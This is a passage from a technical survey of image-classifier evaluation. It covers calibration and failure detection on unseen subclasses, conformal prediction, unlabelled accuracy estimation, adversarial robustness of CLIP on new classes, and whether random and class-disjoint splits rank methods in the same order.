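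Even the right temperature would do little to improve failure detection. Lowering every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged if the images keep the same ranking by confidence. Temperature scaling mostly preserves this ranking, although it can swap some images when there are more than two labels.

### Detecting unfamiliar subclasses

Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar images did not solve this problem on ResNet-50. The first uses the model's confidence, and the second uses an "energy" score computed from all the model's raw outputs. The third uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest training class. The AUROC is the chance that a random image of an unseen subclass is rated more unfamiliar than a random image of a seen one.

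The two output scores reached about 0.70 to 0.74 on ImageNet-25 and the BREEDS tasks, and 0.56 on iNaturalist. A confidence cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of images from seen subclasses caught only 12% to 16% of images from unseen subclasses, and 6% on iNaturalist. At the 16% rate, a detector in the running example would flag 100 of the 2,000 images from seen subclasses and 1,600 of the 10,000 from unseen ones.

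The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.45 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers think this happened because a network trained only to label dogs as "dog" learns similar features for all of them, so huskies end up close to beagles and poodles. The Mahalanobis distance scored higher, at 0.75, with the pretrained network on ImageNet-25.

### How many subclasses the model trained on

These averages combine labels with very different results. On ImageNet-25, the label "dog" has 117 seen subclasses, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.0% on unseen breeds, with an ECE of 2.2 points. The label "big cat" has three seen subclasses, and accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3% on unseen ones, with an ECE of 80.6 points, so the network misclassified almost every new big cat with high confidence. Across the 25 labels, those with more seen subclasses tended to show less overconfidence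 (rank correlation −0.82).

Labels with many subclasses also tend to have more training images. To isolate the effect of the number of subclasses, the researchers trained networks on one to four subclasses per label while keeping the number of images per label fixed. ECE on unseen subclasses fell from 32.5 points with one subclass to 25.8 with four, and accuracy rose from 26.1% to 45.8%. Because ECE here is roughly confidence minus accuracy, average confidence must have risen too, from about 59% to 72%, so the extra subclasses reduced overconfidence by raising accuracy more than confidence.

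A developer can use the count of seen subclasses as a rough warning. Keeping only the better-covered half of the labels cut average overconfidence from 21.6 to 10.2 points. But the count did not reliably identify which individual labels would fail.

### Failure detection on four kinds of test

Jaeger and colleagues compared failure detection on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen subclasses and entirely new classes. They tested 12 confidence scores on convolutional networks and 9 on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Some scores came from research on detecting errors and others from research on detecting unfamiliar images.

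Their results on Entity-13, the broadest BREEDS task, suggest that pretraining does not fully solve the problem. The transformer's pretraining data covered the held-out subclasses, yet on them its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 75.9%, its ECE rose from 2 to 21 points and its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.78. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 63.6%, and its ECE and AUROC changed by almost the same amounts as the transformer's. The transformer still made fewer undetected errors. When only the most confident predictions were accepted, the error rate among them, averaged over all possible cutoffs, was 10.5% for the transformer and 17.5% for ResNet-50. This difference comes from the transformer's higher accuracy, since both networks' confidence scores separated correct from incorrect predictions about equally well.

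CIFAR-100 is the one dataset on which they ran all four kinds of test. These are the transformer's AUROCs for two scores:

| Test images | Ordinary confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| New images of familiar classes | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Corrupted images of familiar classes | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Unseen subclasses of familiar superclasses | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
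| New classes, from Tiny ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best score on new classes but the worst on unseen subclasses, where it was close to guessing, so a class-disjoint test would have favoured it. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the subclass result comes from a separate model with 19 superclass labels. In the new-class tests, the researchers also count every prediction on a new class as an error and leave out mistakes on familiar classes.

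No score beat ordinary confidence across all the tests. Jaeger and colleagues also group new hospitals and camera sites with unseen subclasses. Ordinary confidence detected the transformer's errors slightly better at new camera sites than at familiar ones (0.89 against 0.87), but much worse on tissue images from new hospitals than on those from familiar ones (0.79 against 0.98).

They also found that storing probabilities with 32 bits, as computers usually do, rounds many very high confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On familiar Entity-13 images, this rounding alone lowered the transformer's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.89, about a third of the drop caused by unseen subclasses. Calculating with 64 bits avoids the problem.

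### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels, such as "dog or fox", with a guarantee that the set contains the correct label at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. To build the sets, a developer needs *n* labelled calibration images that the model did not train on. The developer scores each one, for example as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For 90%, the cutoff is the score at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 999 images, that is the 900th score. If it equals 0.7, the set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

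The guarantee holds if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A random split satisfies this, but the 90% is an average over the mixture of subclasses. Suppose the sets contain the correct label for 94% of easy images and 74% of hard ones. If 80% of the images are easy, the average is 90%. If only 20% are easy, it drops to 78%.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, correct for such changes in proportions. They train a second classifier to estimate which subpopulation a test image comes from, then give more weight to calibration images from that subpopulation. If *λ*ₖ is the estimated probability of subpopulation *k*, which has *n*ₖ calibration images, and *m*ₖ(*q*) of these score at or below *q*, the new cutoff is the smallest *q* for which

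sum over *k* of *λ*ₖ × *m*ₖ(*q*) / (*n*ₖ + 1) ≥ 0.9

The guarantee then provably holds for any mixture of the known subpopulations if the second classifier's probabilities are suitably calibrated. A variant averages *λ*ₖ over the whole test set and needs only probabilities that are right on average for each mixture.

The experiments used 26 groups of three ImageNet classes from the BREEDS hierarchy and 100 test sets with very uneven proportions. With a target of 90%, standard conformal prediction on a vision transformer covered the correct label 90.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points between test sets. The paper's two methods averaged 91.0% and 91.2%, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.6 points. When the subpopulations had no labels, weighting calibration images by their similarity to the test image also reduced the variation, but by less and without a proof.

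The groups come from BREEDS, but every subpopulation in the test also appears among the calibration images, so this is not a subclass hold-out. Reweighting cannot make up for a missing subclass, and weighting by similarity could even mislead, since a network trained on broad labels may give huskies and beagles similar features.

A guarantee for new subclasses requires the assumption, used earlier in discussing precision, that the held-out subclasses are random draws from a larger population. A developer can then calibrate on one random image from each. An image from another randomly drawn subclass is exchangeable with these images, so the guarantee holds on average over the population. The 20 held-out subclasses in the running example would be enough for a 90% guarantee, with the 19th score as the cutoff. A useful 99% guarantee would require at least 99 subclasses.

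### Estimating accuracy without labels

Because of this overconfidence, a model's average confidence is a poor estimate of its accuracy on unlabelled images of new subclasses. Better methods use labelled images of familiar subclasses to choose a cutoff score, so that the share of images scoring below it equals the model's error rate. They then estimate the error rate on new images as the share that scores below the same cutoff. This assumes that scores relate to errors in the same way on the new images. ATC-NE, one such method, scores each image by how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the labels. COTT also uses the label proportions of the training data.

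Li and colleagues add a second model, CLIP, which compares each picture with the names of the labels. They first adjust CLIP's temperature so that its probabilities resemble those of the model under test. They then average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and score each image by how well the tested model agrees with the average. Finally, they use a cutoff from familiar images to turn these scores into an estimated error rate.

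The table averages their results over the four BREEDS tasks. Both columns include corrupted and newly collected photographs, so the images of seen subclasses are not ordinary test images either.

| Method | Average error, seen subclasses (points) | Average error, unseen subclasses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.1 | 20.2 |
| ATC-NE | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| COTT | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Li and colleagues, with CLIP | 8.3 | 5.9 |
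| Li and colleagues, with SigLIP, a similar model | 6.5 | 8.2 |

On unseen subclasses, the CLIP method was more accurate than COTT on Living-17 and Entity-30 and slightly less accurate on the other two tasks. The method relies on CLIP recognising subclasses that the tested model was not trained on. CLIP is likely to recognise common animals and objects, but less likely to recognise the subjects of specialised images. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average error over all 18 of their tests rose only from 6.5 to 8.1 points, which means that the cutoff, rather than CLIP, accounts for much of the method's accuracy.

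COTT was much better on seen subclasses, and the CLIP method was slightly better on unseen ones. A developer who does not know whether the new images contain unfamiliar subclasses has little basis for choosing between the two methods, and may do better to label a few hundred images and measure accuracy directly.

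## Does resistance to perturbations carry over to classes the model never saw?

Resistance to perturbations partly carries over to classes the model never saw. In retrieval tests, training on attacked images of some bird species, car models or products also made networks much harder to fool on species, models or products they hadn't seen. When researchers trained CLIP to withstand attacks on ImageNet, its robust accuracy rose about as much on 15 other datasets as on ImageNet. But further tuning on half the classes of a dataset adds about 13 points of robust accuracy on those classes and little or nothing on the other half. Few experiments test the same model on both seen and unseen classes, and most that do use CLIP or models that identify classes from descriptions.

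### How to score an attack on new classes

In a retrieval test scored by Recall@1, an attacker tries to move a photo's features away from those of its own class, so that the image with the most similar features belongs to another class. In a few-shot task, the attacker alters the images the model has to classify, but not the labelled examples.

CLIP works from class names. One network turns the image into a list of features *z*, and another turns a phrase such as "a photo of a puffin" into a list *t* of the same length. The probability of class *i* depends on how similar the two lists are:

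probability of class *i* = exp(cos(*z*, *t*ᵢ) / *τ*) / sum over all classes *j* of exp(cos(*z*, *t*ⱼ) / *τ*)

Here cos is cosine similarity and *τ* is a temperature. The attacker searches for the small change to the image that most reduces the probability of the correct name. With a distance limit *ε* of 4/255, the attack can change each colour value in each pixel by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

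A subclass hold-out would need none of this, because its labels stay the same. But the BREEDS tests of adversarial training measured accuracy on unaltered images, and all the experiments below give the new classes new labels.

### Retrieving new birds, cars and products

For the class-disjoint retrieval tests mentioned earlier, Panum and colleagues trained two versions of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, one normally and one on attacked images. Their attack on the test photos took five steps and could change each pixel by at most 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The table gives Recall@1 for one of their two training losses.

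| Dataset | Normal training, clean | Normal training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 59.1% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% |
| Cars196 | 74.0% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% |
| Stanford Online Products | 71.8% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 16 to 53 points on classes absent from that training, so some resistance carried over. It lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 1 to 5 points.

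The table can't show how much resistance the models lost on new classes, because Panum and colleagues did not test the same models on new images of the training classes. If the CUB model also scored about 20% on attacked photos of familiar species, its resistance carried over almost completely, but if it scored 50%, it lost more than half of its robust accuracy on new species. Setting aside a few photos of each training species would have supplied the missing half of the four-cell design. Robust few-shot tests have the same gap unless researchers also run tasks on new images of the training classes.

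The adversarially trained model kept 80% of its clean accuracy on the products and only 35% on the birds, but this difference doesn't show whether resistance carries over to new classes either. Resistance might carry over better on the products dataset because it has more than 11,000 training classes, while CUB has 100. But it may also be easier to make a model confuse two similar birds than two unrelated products, whether or not the model trained on them.

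These scores also rest on the assumption that the attacker can alter only the query photo. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, points out that this assumption fails in clustering, where a program sorts unlabelled photos into groups and an attacker may have altered any of them. Suppose an attack can move a photo's features by up to 0.3. Two photos of the same species that start 0.4 apart can end up 0.7 apart if the attacker alters one of them, and 1.0 apart if the attacker alters both.

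Ke tested clustering on CUB, Cars196 and a clothing dataset, and found that defences adapted from ordinary classifiers gave poor protection. An ensemble of models, each trained on a different selection of the training data, did much better. Good retrieval on perturbed images of new classes is therefore weak evidence that the same model can cluster them reliably.

### Why unseen classes can look safer than they are

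Models that identify classes from written attributes allow a direct comparison of seen and unseen classes, because researchers often let them choose among both together. Attacks tend to reduce accuracy by fewer points on unseen classes, but two analyses suggest that much of this apparent resistance is not real.

After the weak attack on birds described earlier, the model kept about the same share of its accuracy on seen and unseen species. Yucel and colleagues also found that the attack overturned about 81% of the correct predictions on unseen species, compared with 55% on seen ones. It also corrected about 20% of the wrong predictions on unseen species, since an attack that changes a wrong prediction sometimes changes it to the right class.

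About 74% of the predictions on unseen species were wrong before the attack, so these accidental corrections account for roughly 15 of the 18.5 points of accuracy that remained. The estimate is rough because the published percentages are averages over classes. The corrections disappeared when Yucel and colleagues attacked only images that the model had labelled correctly. They did not find this effect in their 2022 study of noise, blur and other corruptions.

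Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, found another cause. Attribute-based models favour the classes they trained on, so developers usually subtract a fixed penalty from the score of every seen class. On CUB, with 150 seen and 50 unseen species, a model named ReZSL gave these results:

| Test | Seen accuracy | Unseen accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 73.8% | 71.9% |
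| Five-step attack, original penalty | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Five-step attack, penalty chosen again after the attack | 17.3% | 17.4% |

With the original penalty, unseen species look far more resistant than seen ones, probably because the attack searches for a wrong answer without applying the penalty. The penalty lowers the scores of seen species, so it can rule out the wrong answer when the attack pushes a photo of an unseen species towards a seen one. For a photo of a seen species, it lowers the score of the correct answer as well. Once Peng and colleagues chose the penalty again, the difference vanished.

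They also designed an attack that widens the gap between the scores of seen and unseen classes. After ten steps, ReZSL's accuracy on both groups was 1.6%, even with the best penalty. These models had no adversarial training, so the experiments show that attacks succeed on both kinds of class, but not whether trained resistance carries over.

### Training CLIP on one dataset and attacking it on others

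CLIP was trained on about 400 million pairs of images and text. It can label pictures from many datasets without further training, but small adversarial changes to the pictures can make it mislabel them. *Zero-shot adversarial robustness* is its accuracy under such attacks on datasets not used to make it robust.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) compares several methods that train on ImageNet. One of them, FARE, uses attacked images but no labels. The table gives robust accuracy under a 100-step attack with *ε* = 1/255.

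| Model | ImageNet | Average of 15 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| CLIP after FARE training on ImageNet | 26.0% | 31.2% |
| Gain (points) | 22.2 | 23.1 |

The paper's averages, 7.85% and 30.86%, include ImageNet. The model is more robust on the other datasets than on ImageNet, which it trained on, but so was the original CLIP. One reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 labels and some of the others have only 10. Comparing gains over the original CLIP removes most of this difference in difficulty, and the gains are almost equal.

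However, a new dataset does not always contain new classes. Tiny-ImageNet, one of the 15, consists entirely of ImageNet classes, and several others show common animals and vehicles. Robust accuracy rose by 41 points on a dataset of cat and dog breeds and by 39 on STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, but by only 11 on satellite images and 4 on aircraft models. Low clean accuracy explains part of this difference, since the original CLIP identified only 16% of the aircraft correctly without any attack. Even so, the average gain of 23 points is a poor estimate of the gain on classes unlike ImageNet's.

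Robust training can also reduce clean accuracy on other datasets. TeCoA, an earlier method, trains CLIP to match attacked images with the correct class names. *Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduced FARE, reports that TeCoA did best on ImageNet, both with and without attacks, but lost much of CLIP's clean accuracy on 13 other datasets. FARE kept considerably more. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), where training used Tiny-ImageNet, TeCoA lowered average clean accuracy over 16 datasets by 13.0 points. The paper's own method, which guides training with the original CLIP, kept clean accuracy close to CLIP's and raised average robust accuracy by 14.6 points.

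A few images of each class can be enough for this kind of training. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, used 16 images from each ImageNet class, or 1.25% of the dataset. Their method, FAP, reached 48.2% clean and 25.1% robust accuracy on other datasets. An older method that used all of ImageNet reached 46.6% clean and 25.2% robust accuracy.

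### Tuning on half of a dataset's classes

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that divide the classes of one dataset into two halves. Researchers tune CLIP on 16 images of each class in the first half, then attack held-out images from both halves. The first half are called "base" or seen classes, and the second half "new" or unseen classes. "Unseen" means absent from the tuning, since CLIP's original training data probably included many of these classes.

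These experiments mostly use prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and replaces the words "a photo of a" before the class name with a few vectors learned in training. Some methods also add similar inputs on the image side. In adversarial prompt tuning, these inputs are trained on attacked images.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues averaged results over 11 datasets, with *ε* = 1/255. On seen classes, FAP's accuracy was 70.5% on clean images and 38.1% under attack, so it kept 54% of its clean accuracy. On unseen classes, its accuracy fell from 49.6% to 21.9% under attack, so it kept 44%. An older method scored about the same under attack on seen and unseen classes, 14.4% and 13.4%, but only because it was much less robust than FAP on seen classes.

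Putting more weight on robustness during tuning mainly helped the seen classes. When Zhou, Lin and colleagues raised that weight from 1 to 2.5, robust accuracy rose by 5.1 points on seen classes and 1.6 on unseen ones, while clean accuracy on unseen classes fell by 4.0 points. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) presented a later method that reached 41.8% robust accuracy on seen classes and 26.3% on unseen ones. Both figures are higher than FAP's, but the gap between seen and unseen classes is almost as large, at 15.5 points compared with 16.2 for FAP.

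### What a control model adds

When a dataset is split by class, one half may be harder than the other, as *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) warns for the same kind of split. The original CLIP, which was not trained specifically on either half, scored very differently on the two halves of some datasets.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, provide a suitable control. Alongside the tuned models, they tested a CLIP model that TeCoA had made robust but that had no tuning on the seen half. These are their averages over 11 datasets, with a stronger limit of *ε* = 4/255:

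| Method | Seen, clean | Seen, attacked | Unseen, clean | Unseen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (control) | 44.5% | 14.6% | 42.2% | 16.1% |
| APT | 58.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| FAP | 58.0% | 28.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% |
| ADAPT | 60.0% | 27.5% | 39.0% | 15.7% |
| ADAPT-M | 56.8% | 28.5% | 41.4% | 17.8% |

APT tunes only the text prompt. Chen and colleagues improved on it with ADAPT, and ADAPT-M also adds inputs to the image side. Compared with the control, all four methods gained 13 or 14 points of robust accuracy on seen classes. On unseen classes, APT lost 5.2 points, FAP and ADAPT changed by half a point or less, and ADAPT-M gained 1.6.

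On cat and dog breeds, tuning added 11.4 points to the score under attack for seen breeds but only 3.8 for unseen ones. ADAPT-M scored 31.5% on seen breeds and 33.0% on unseen ones, while the control scored 20.2% and 29.3%. The unseen breeds were easier from the start, so without the control, all of ADAPT-M's resistance would seem to have carried over.

The tuned models have even less of an advantage under a stronger attack. Chen and colleagues also tested the unseen classes of ten datasets with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The control, which had no extra tuning, scored 13.2%, compared with 13.8% for ADAPT-M, 12.6% for ADAPT, 12.2% for FAP and 8.6% for APT. Three of the four tuned models were less robust than the control. There are no AutoAttack figures for seen classes, so the size of the gap between seen and unseen classes under this attack is unknown.

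### Lost resistance or lost recognition?

As in the four-cell design, the clean scores help separate the effect of the attack from poor recognition of new classes. On unseen classes, APT's clean accuracy was 29% lower than the control's (30.1% against 42.2%). Under attack, APT kept 36% of its clean accuracy and the control kept 38%. Most of APT's loss therefore came from recognizing the new classes less well even without an attack.

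Chen and colleagues put more emphasis on resistance. They argue that tuning finds shortcuts, features that help against attacks on the seen classes but do not work for others. During training on Caltech101, a dataset of common objects, they found that the gap between the loss on attacked and clean images stayed nearly constant for seen classes but kept growing for unseen ones. This suggests that some resistance was lost as well.

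They illustrate the idea with an artificial dataset in which each image is two numbers. The first reflects what the image shows, and the second is a shortcut. The two seen groups are centred on (1.5, 3) and (−1.5, −3), so the shortcut separates them more widely, and a classifier given ordinary adversarial tuning relies mainly on it. The shortcut changes sign in the unseen groups, which are centred on (1.5, −3) and (−1.5, 3), and robust accuracy falls to 0%. But a classifier that relies mainly on the shortcut would get these groups wrong even without an attack, so the example also shows a failure of recognition.

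ADAPT tries to prevent this with decoy prompts. It trains the decoys to classify attacked images while staying unlike ordinary descriptions of the classes, so that they pick up the shortcuts. It then trains the real prompt to point in a different direction from the decoys, while staying close to the ordinary description to preserve what CLIP had already learned. When Chen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, accuracy fell most when they stopped keeping the prompt close to the ordinary description. Robust accuracy on unseen classes fell from 15.7% to 12.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 39.0% to 34.1%. Removing the separation from the decoys lowered robust accuracy to 13.2%.

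The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On satellite images, APT's accuracy on unseen classes was 12.0% clean and 5.3% under attack, compared with 30.9% and 22.4% for the control. APT's clean accuracy was worse than random guessing among the five unseen land types. FAP did better than the control on the same images, with 28.0% under attack, so tuning on only five classes does not always destroy resistance on the others. On car models, even APT was slightly more robust than the control on unseen classes, at 3.1% compared with 2.1%, although both scores are too low to be useful.

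## Do the two kinds of split rank methods in the same order?

Random and class-based splits tend to single out the same methods as much better or worse than the rest, but they often rank methods differently when the scores are a point or two apart. Ordinary classifiers that are more accurate on familiar images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too. In few-shot learning, however, the method that ranks first on new tasks from familiar classes can rank third on tasks from new classes.

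### What a few-shot benchmark samples

Setlur and colleagues studied meta-learning, in which a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones from a few examples. They treat the task rather than the class as the unit sampled, so they regard miniImageNet and similar benchmarks as tests under distribution shift.

If training and test tasks came from the same distribution, they argue, both would draw on one larger pool of classes. If that pool had 100 classes, a thousand random five-class tasks would almost certainly use all of them, leaving none for a separate test. If it had 10,000, the same thousand tasks would use about 3,900. Few-shot methods usually train on more than a thousand tasks, yet miniImageNet's training tasks use only 64 classes, and its test tasks use none of those 64. Neither a small pool nor a large one would plausibly produce this pattern.

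The class is arguably the more natural unit. If someone divides a random sample of classes at random, the test classes come from the same population as the training classes, as the standard errors for new subclasses given earlier assume. But the training data then amount to 64 draws from that population, even if a program can assemble millions of tasks from them. A method could become very good at telling those 64 classes apart and gain little that helps with a new class. Comparing the order of methods on the two kinds of task is one way to test whether this happens in practice.

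### Where the order reversed

Setlur and colleagues compared four methods. Prototypical networks average the features of each class's labelled examples and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average. Two others fit a simple classifier to the features in each task, one with ridge regression and the other with a support vector machine (SVM). The fourth, FOMAML, adjusts the network's weights for each task.

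The in-distribution tests used two datasets where tasks can be sampled at random. In FEMNIST, each task is to recognise one writer's handwritten characters, and the split divided about 3,500 writers at random. In Zappos, each task is to pick out shoes with a particular pair of attributes, and the training and test pairs came from the same 36 attributes. Another version of Zappos used only new attributes for testing. The Zappos columns below use five examples from each of two classes, and the miniImageNet column uses five examples from each of five classes.

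| Method | FEMNIST | Zappos, 1,000 training tasks | Zappos, 50 training tasks | Zappos, new attributes | miniImageNet, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 94.7% | 86.6% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Ridge regression | 94.7% | 85.6% | 74.8% | 73.5% | 77.2% |
| SVM | 94.2% | 85.1% | 74.1% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| FOMAML | not tested | 80.1% | 69.9% | 68.1% | 76.0% |

Prototypical networks come first or joint first on the in-distribution tests and third on miniImageNet, where the SVM comes first. On FEMNIST, though, the top three methods are within half a point of each other, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The gap between prototypical networks and the SVM is clearer on Zappos, at 1.5 points with 1,000 training tasks and 3.6 with 50. On miniImageNet, the SVM leads by 1.5 points.

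The datasets also differ in many ways besides how they were split, and handwriting, shoes and ImageNet photographs may suit different methods. The Zappos test with new attributes supports this explanation, because the order reversed between datasets but stayed the same when the split changed within Zappos, with prototypical networks still first and the SVM third.

### Varying the split within one dataset

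Setlur and colleagues tested models on both familiar and new classes within the same few-shot benchmarks. For miniImageNet, they built new test tasks from about 700 unused ImageNet photographs of each training class. For three other benchmarks, they set aside about a fifth of each training class's images. Each trained model then had two scores, one on new images of familiar classes and one on new classes.

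The methods still ranked differently on familiar classes than on new ones. On familiar classes, the four methods ranked in the same order in all four benchmarks as they had on FEMNIST and Zappos. Two other methods, which start with ordinary supervised training on all the training classes, beat every meta-learning method on new classes but did not beat the best of them on familiar ones.

Some training choices had the same effect. Training prototypical networks on tasks with more classes improved their accuracy on new classes and lowered it on familiar ones. FOMAML did better on familiar classes with a higher learning rate and on new classes with a lower one. Reusing the same labelled examples of each class throughout training also improved accuracy on new classes and lowered it on familiar ones, probably because it made the training tasks less varied.

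This is better evidence than the comparison across datasets, since the images come from one source and each pair of scores comes from one model. But the familiar and new tasks contain different classes, and a method might suit one group better for reasons unrelated to training. Swapping the two groups and training again, as in the four-cell design, would rule this out.

### How often 20 test classes give the wrong order

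A ranking on new classes can also be wrong because the test includes too few classes. Setlur and colleagues chose a prototypical network and a ridge regression model whose accuracies differed by 0.5 points over 120 unused ImageNet classes. They then compared the two models on 100 random sets of 20 classes, the number in miniImageNet's test set. The worse model scored higher in 15% of the sets. In another 25%, the better model's lead was more than twice its true size.

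With a larger pool of 552 classes, the order was wrong 20% of the time when the true difference was 0.5 points and 10% of the time when it was 1 point. Testing on 160 classes instead of 20 reduced the error rate for the 0.5-point difference from 20% to zero. Two ordinary classifiers that differed by 0.5 points changed places in only 3% of random test sets with 100 images per class. The SVM's 1.5-point lead on miniImageNet is larger than the differences in these simulations, so it is less likely to be due to which 20 classes were used for testing, but many published improvements are under 1 point.

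Developers face a similar ranking problem when they choose which saved version of a model to keep. On miniImageNet, a prototypical network's accuracy on the validation classes kept rising while its accuracy on the test classes began to fall after 30 passes through the training data. On FC-100, which splits CIFAR-100 by superclass, choosing by validation classes lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points, depending on the method. Choosing by accuracy on new images of the training classes worked well on one benchmark but poorly on another.

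### Class splits of rising difficulty

There is no single class-based ranking to compare with the random one, since a dataset's classes can be divided in many ways. Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, built series of increasingly hard class-disjoint splits for the three retrieval datasets, CUB, Cars196 and Stanford Online Products. They measured the difference between training and test images with the Fréchet distance:

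distance = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + trace(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½)

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the average features of the two sets, computed by a network trained on ImageNet, and *Σ*₁ and *Σ*₂ describe how the features vary around those averages. To make a split harder, they swapped training classes that were more like the test set than like the rest of the training set for test classes that were more like the training set than like the rest of the test set. When swaps no longer increased the distance, they removed the classes still closest to the other set, keeping at least half of the data.

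The standard Cars196 split has a distance of only 8.6, compared with 2.3 for a random split of its images and 123 for the hardest class split. The standard products split is also close to random. The standard CUB split is further away, at 52.6 compared with 4.9 for a random split. New classes do not guarantee a large shift by this measure. The 98 test car models in Cars196 are new to the network, but as a group they look much like the 98 training models.

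Milbich and colleagues trained eight methods on every split. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, but on CUB and Cars196 the order of methods mostly held. These are the Recall@1 scores of five of the methods on Cars196:

| Method | Standard split | Hardest split |
|---|---|---|
| S2SD | 87.9% | 72.6% |
| ProxyAnchor | 85.3% | 66.4% |
| R-Margin | 85.2% | 69.2% |
| Multisimilarity | 84.3% | 66.0% |
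| ArcFace | 81.7% | 62.6% |

S2SD ranks first and ArcFace last on both splits, and the gap between them grows from 6 points on the standard split to 10 on the hardest. Only ProxyAnchor and R-Margin change order. They are almost tied on the standard split, but the one that scores slightly higher there loses by nearly 3 points on the hardest split.

The order was less stable on Stanford Online Products. ArcFace beat Multisimilarity by 0.3 points on the standard split but trailed it by 0.9 on the sixth of the eight splits. ProxyAnchor also fell behind. ArcFace and ProxyAnchor both learn a reference point for each training class, and Milbich and colleagues found them surprisingly sensitive to harder splits of this dataset.

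The choice of dataset mattered even more for general-purpose models. BiT, a network pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, beat the specialised methods on the CUB birds dataset without training on it, but did much worse than them on cars and products.

### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

For ordinary classifiers, there is much more evidence that rankings carry over. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets, the points lay close to a straight line once both accuracies were put on a probit scale:

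Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + *b*

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is −1. Models with familiar accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% would have shifted accuracies of 44%, 61% and 74%. All three lose a lot of accuracy, but their order stays the same, as it would for any line with a positive *a*.

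The table shows how well a line fitted several shifts. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs of the same ten classes (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New photographs of the same classes (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
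| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue images from three hospitals | Images from a new hospital | 0.40 |

Changing network size, training length or the number of training images moved a model along the line but rarely off it. None of these shifts is a subclass hold-out, but the BREEDS results described earlier show the same general tendency. Networks that did better on seen subclasses usually did better on unseen ones too.

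The best models can still change order when R² is high, because R² depends mostly on the large differences between good and bad models. For example, the seven pretrained models tested on Living-17 all scored between 97% and 99% on seen animals, but the lowest scorer beat two of the others on unseen animals.

### Where the trend breaks down

The new hospital is the clearest exception in the table. Models that were right on about 95% of tissue images from familiar hospitals ranged from 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on images from the new one. These models would have looked equally good on a random split of the familiar images. Miller and colleagues suspect that one cause is that the test images are similar, because they come from only a few slides. They could produce the same scatter on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few pictures.

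The trend also depends on how researchers divide the familiar data. The wildlife cameras take photographs in bursts, and an early version of the dataset assigned single photographs to training or test at random, so photographs from the same burst could end up in both. Pretrained models all scored highly on the familiar cameras, but their accuracy on new cameras varied widely. A later version divided the photographs by date instead, and the correlation between the two accuracies became much stronger.

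The trend does not hold for adversarial attacks. Ordinary training gives models little or no resistance to attack, however accurate they are on clean images, so clean accuracy cannot be used to rank models by robustness. Robust accuracy on seen classes is not a reliable way to rank them either. In the CLIP experiments with half of each dataset's classes, the control model came last of five under attack on seen classes but third on unseen ones, ahead of two models that had beaten it by about 13 points on seen classes.

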